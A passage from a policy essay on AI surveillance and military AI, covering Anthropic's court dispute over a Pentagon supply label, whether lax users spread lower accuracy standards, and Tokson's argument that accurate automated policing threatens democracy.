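The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that its motives didn't matter under the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress meant the law for saboteurs, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026)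 expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

It is uncertain whether the Pentagon wanted Claude to run autonomous weapons straight away, given Parnell's denial and Hegseth's sympathy for Anthropic's concerns. If it did, the dispute would strongly support the argument about error-tolerant users. The dispute is better evidence that a supplier's limits on how its product is used last only while the customer needs that supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon.

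Anthropic's limits would also have left many people unprotected. The ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and the company supported lawful intelligence work abroad. Claude could help choose targets in Iran as long as a person made the final decision. Foreigners already have little recourse against the American military, and the usage policy it negotiated with Anthropic added little.

### Whether careless users lower the standard for others

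Careless early users might make other institutions less careful. A police chief can defend a questionable system by saying that other forces already use it, and a supplier whose biggest customers are satisfied has less reason to improve its product.

To show this, researchers would have to find that agencies accepted more errors after a careless neighbour adopted the same software, compared with similar agencies that had no such neighbour. Purchasing documents that cited the neighbour's standards would help. A rise in purchases wouldn't be enough to show it, since the software may have improved. No such study seems to exist, and the available evidence is indirect.

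Products do spread from error-tolerant users to other buyers. The builder of IJOP sold another such system to Ningxia, and Chinese companies became more likely to export after winning police contracts in places with unrest. This evidence doesn't show that the later buyers accepted the same error rates.

Contract terms offer better evidence. Hegseth's order applied to all the Pentagon's AI suppliers, so one very large customer could change which terms the whole industry insists on. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. But these terms concern who decides how the military uses AI, and the military could still demand accurate software. OpenAI's deal also reportedly included a "safety layer", though Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

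Shared databases let lax practices spread even when no one adopts a weaker standard. Flock Safety, an American company, has licence plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes informal sharing agreements that let federal agencies get around state limits on the data. Officers must record why they search the system, but the reasons they give are often too vague for an auditor to check. A town's strict rules achieve little if a neighbouring police force will run the search for anyone who asks.

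Visible errors can also make other users stricter. Detroit tightened its rules after a wrongful arrest and a lawsuit. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, software meant to detect welfare fraud, and found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch or had a non-Western nationality. The city disclosed the results and shut the system down after a series of audits. It was the only one of the six systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that officials are known to have formally dismantled. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research finding that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Lax standards are therefore probably more likely to spread among security services and armies, which can hide their errors from the people who might learn from them.

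### Surveillance that would be wrong without errors

A rule that penalizes false positives stops restraining the police once the software rarely produces them. For critics who think the surveillance itself is wrong, the danger is greatest when the software is accurate.

Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that AI policing threatens democracy largely because it is effective. It lets a few people control a large area without needing the loyalty of many officers. When South Korea's president sent soldiers to take over parliament in 2024, they didn't fire on the people who pushed them back, and one retreated after a woman asked if he wasn't ashamed. An automated force would have followed its orders. Software that correctly flagged every jaywalker and speeding driver would also give police a legal reason to stop almost anyone, and they could choose to stop only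 their critics.

An accuracy rule could even help such a system win acceptance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* calls a safeguard symbolic if it makes a system look legitimate without really constraining it, and gives as an example the Israeli army's assurance that analysts verify each target. If Iran's hijab cameras were 99% accurate, the government could truthfully advertise that, and opponents who had campaigned only on the cameras' mistakes would have lost their argument.

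This objection is right about the hijab cameras and Glukhin's arrest, but it doesn't make accuracy rules useless. Someone jailed because of a false match has a serious complaint even if the police were entitled to look for the real thief. Most people probably want the police to look for burglars, and minimum accuracy standards would reduce the number of innocent people they arrest. Accuracy rules become dangerous when they replace the question of whether the state should be looking for someone at all. Amodei treated the two questions separately: his objection to autonomous weapons would disappear if they became reliable and had proper oversight, but his objection to mass domestic surveillance would remain.

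Anastasopoulos and Lian want democracies to treat political blacklists and coercive "social credit" scores as red lines, along with mass biometric identification without safeguards. Better data wouldn't make a political blacklist acceptable. Tokson's proposals are more detailed and would still let American police use a good deal of AI. Courts would oversee camera networks but wouldn't always require a warrant for a particular person. After someone reported a crime, police could search recorded video, but only of the places and people clearly involved. Lawmakers could restrict these searches to serious crimes. The software could not generate its own crime reports.

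Under that last rule, a system like IJOP would be illegal even if its flags were nearly always right, but police could still search a shop's video for the person who burgled it. A legislature that adopts the rule accepts that police will miss some unreported crimes, in return for a limit that still applies when the software improves. Tokson wants courts to impose such limits before automated policing becomes established, because a government that already controls an obedient automated force may be able to ignore them.
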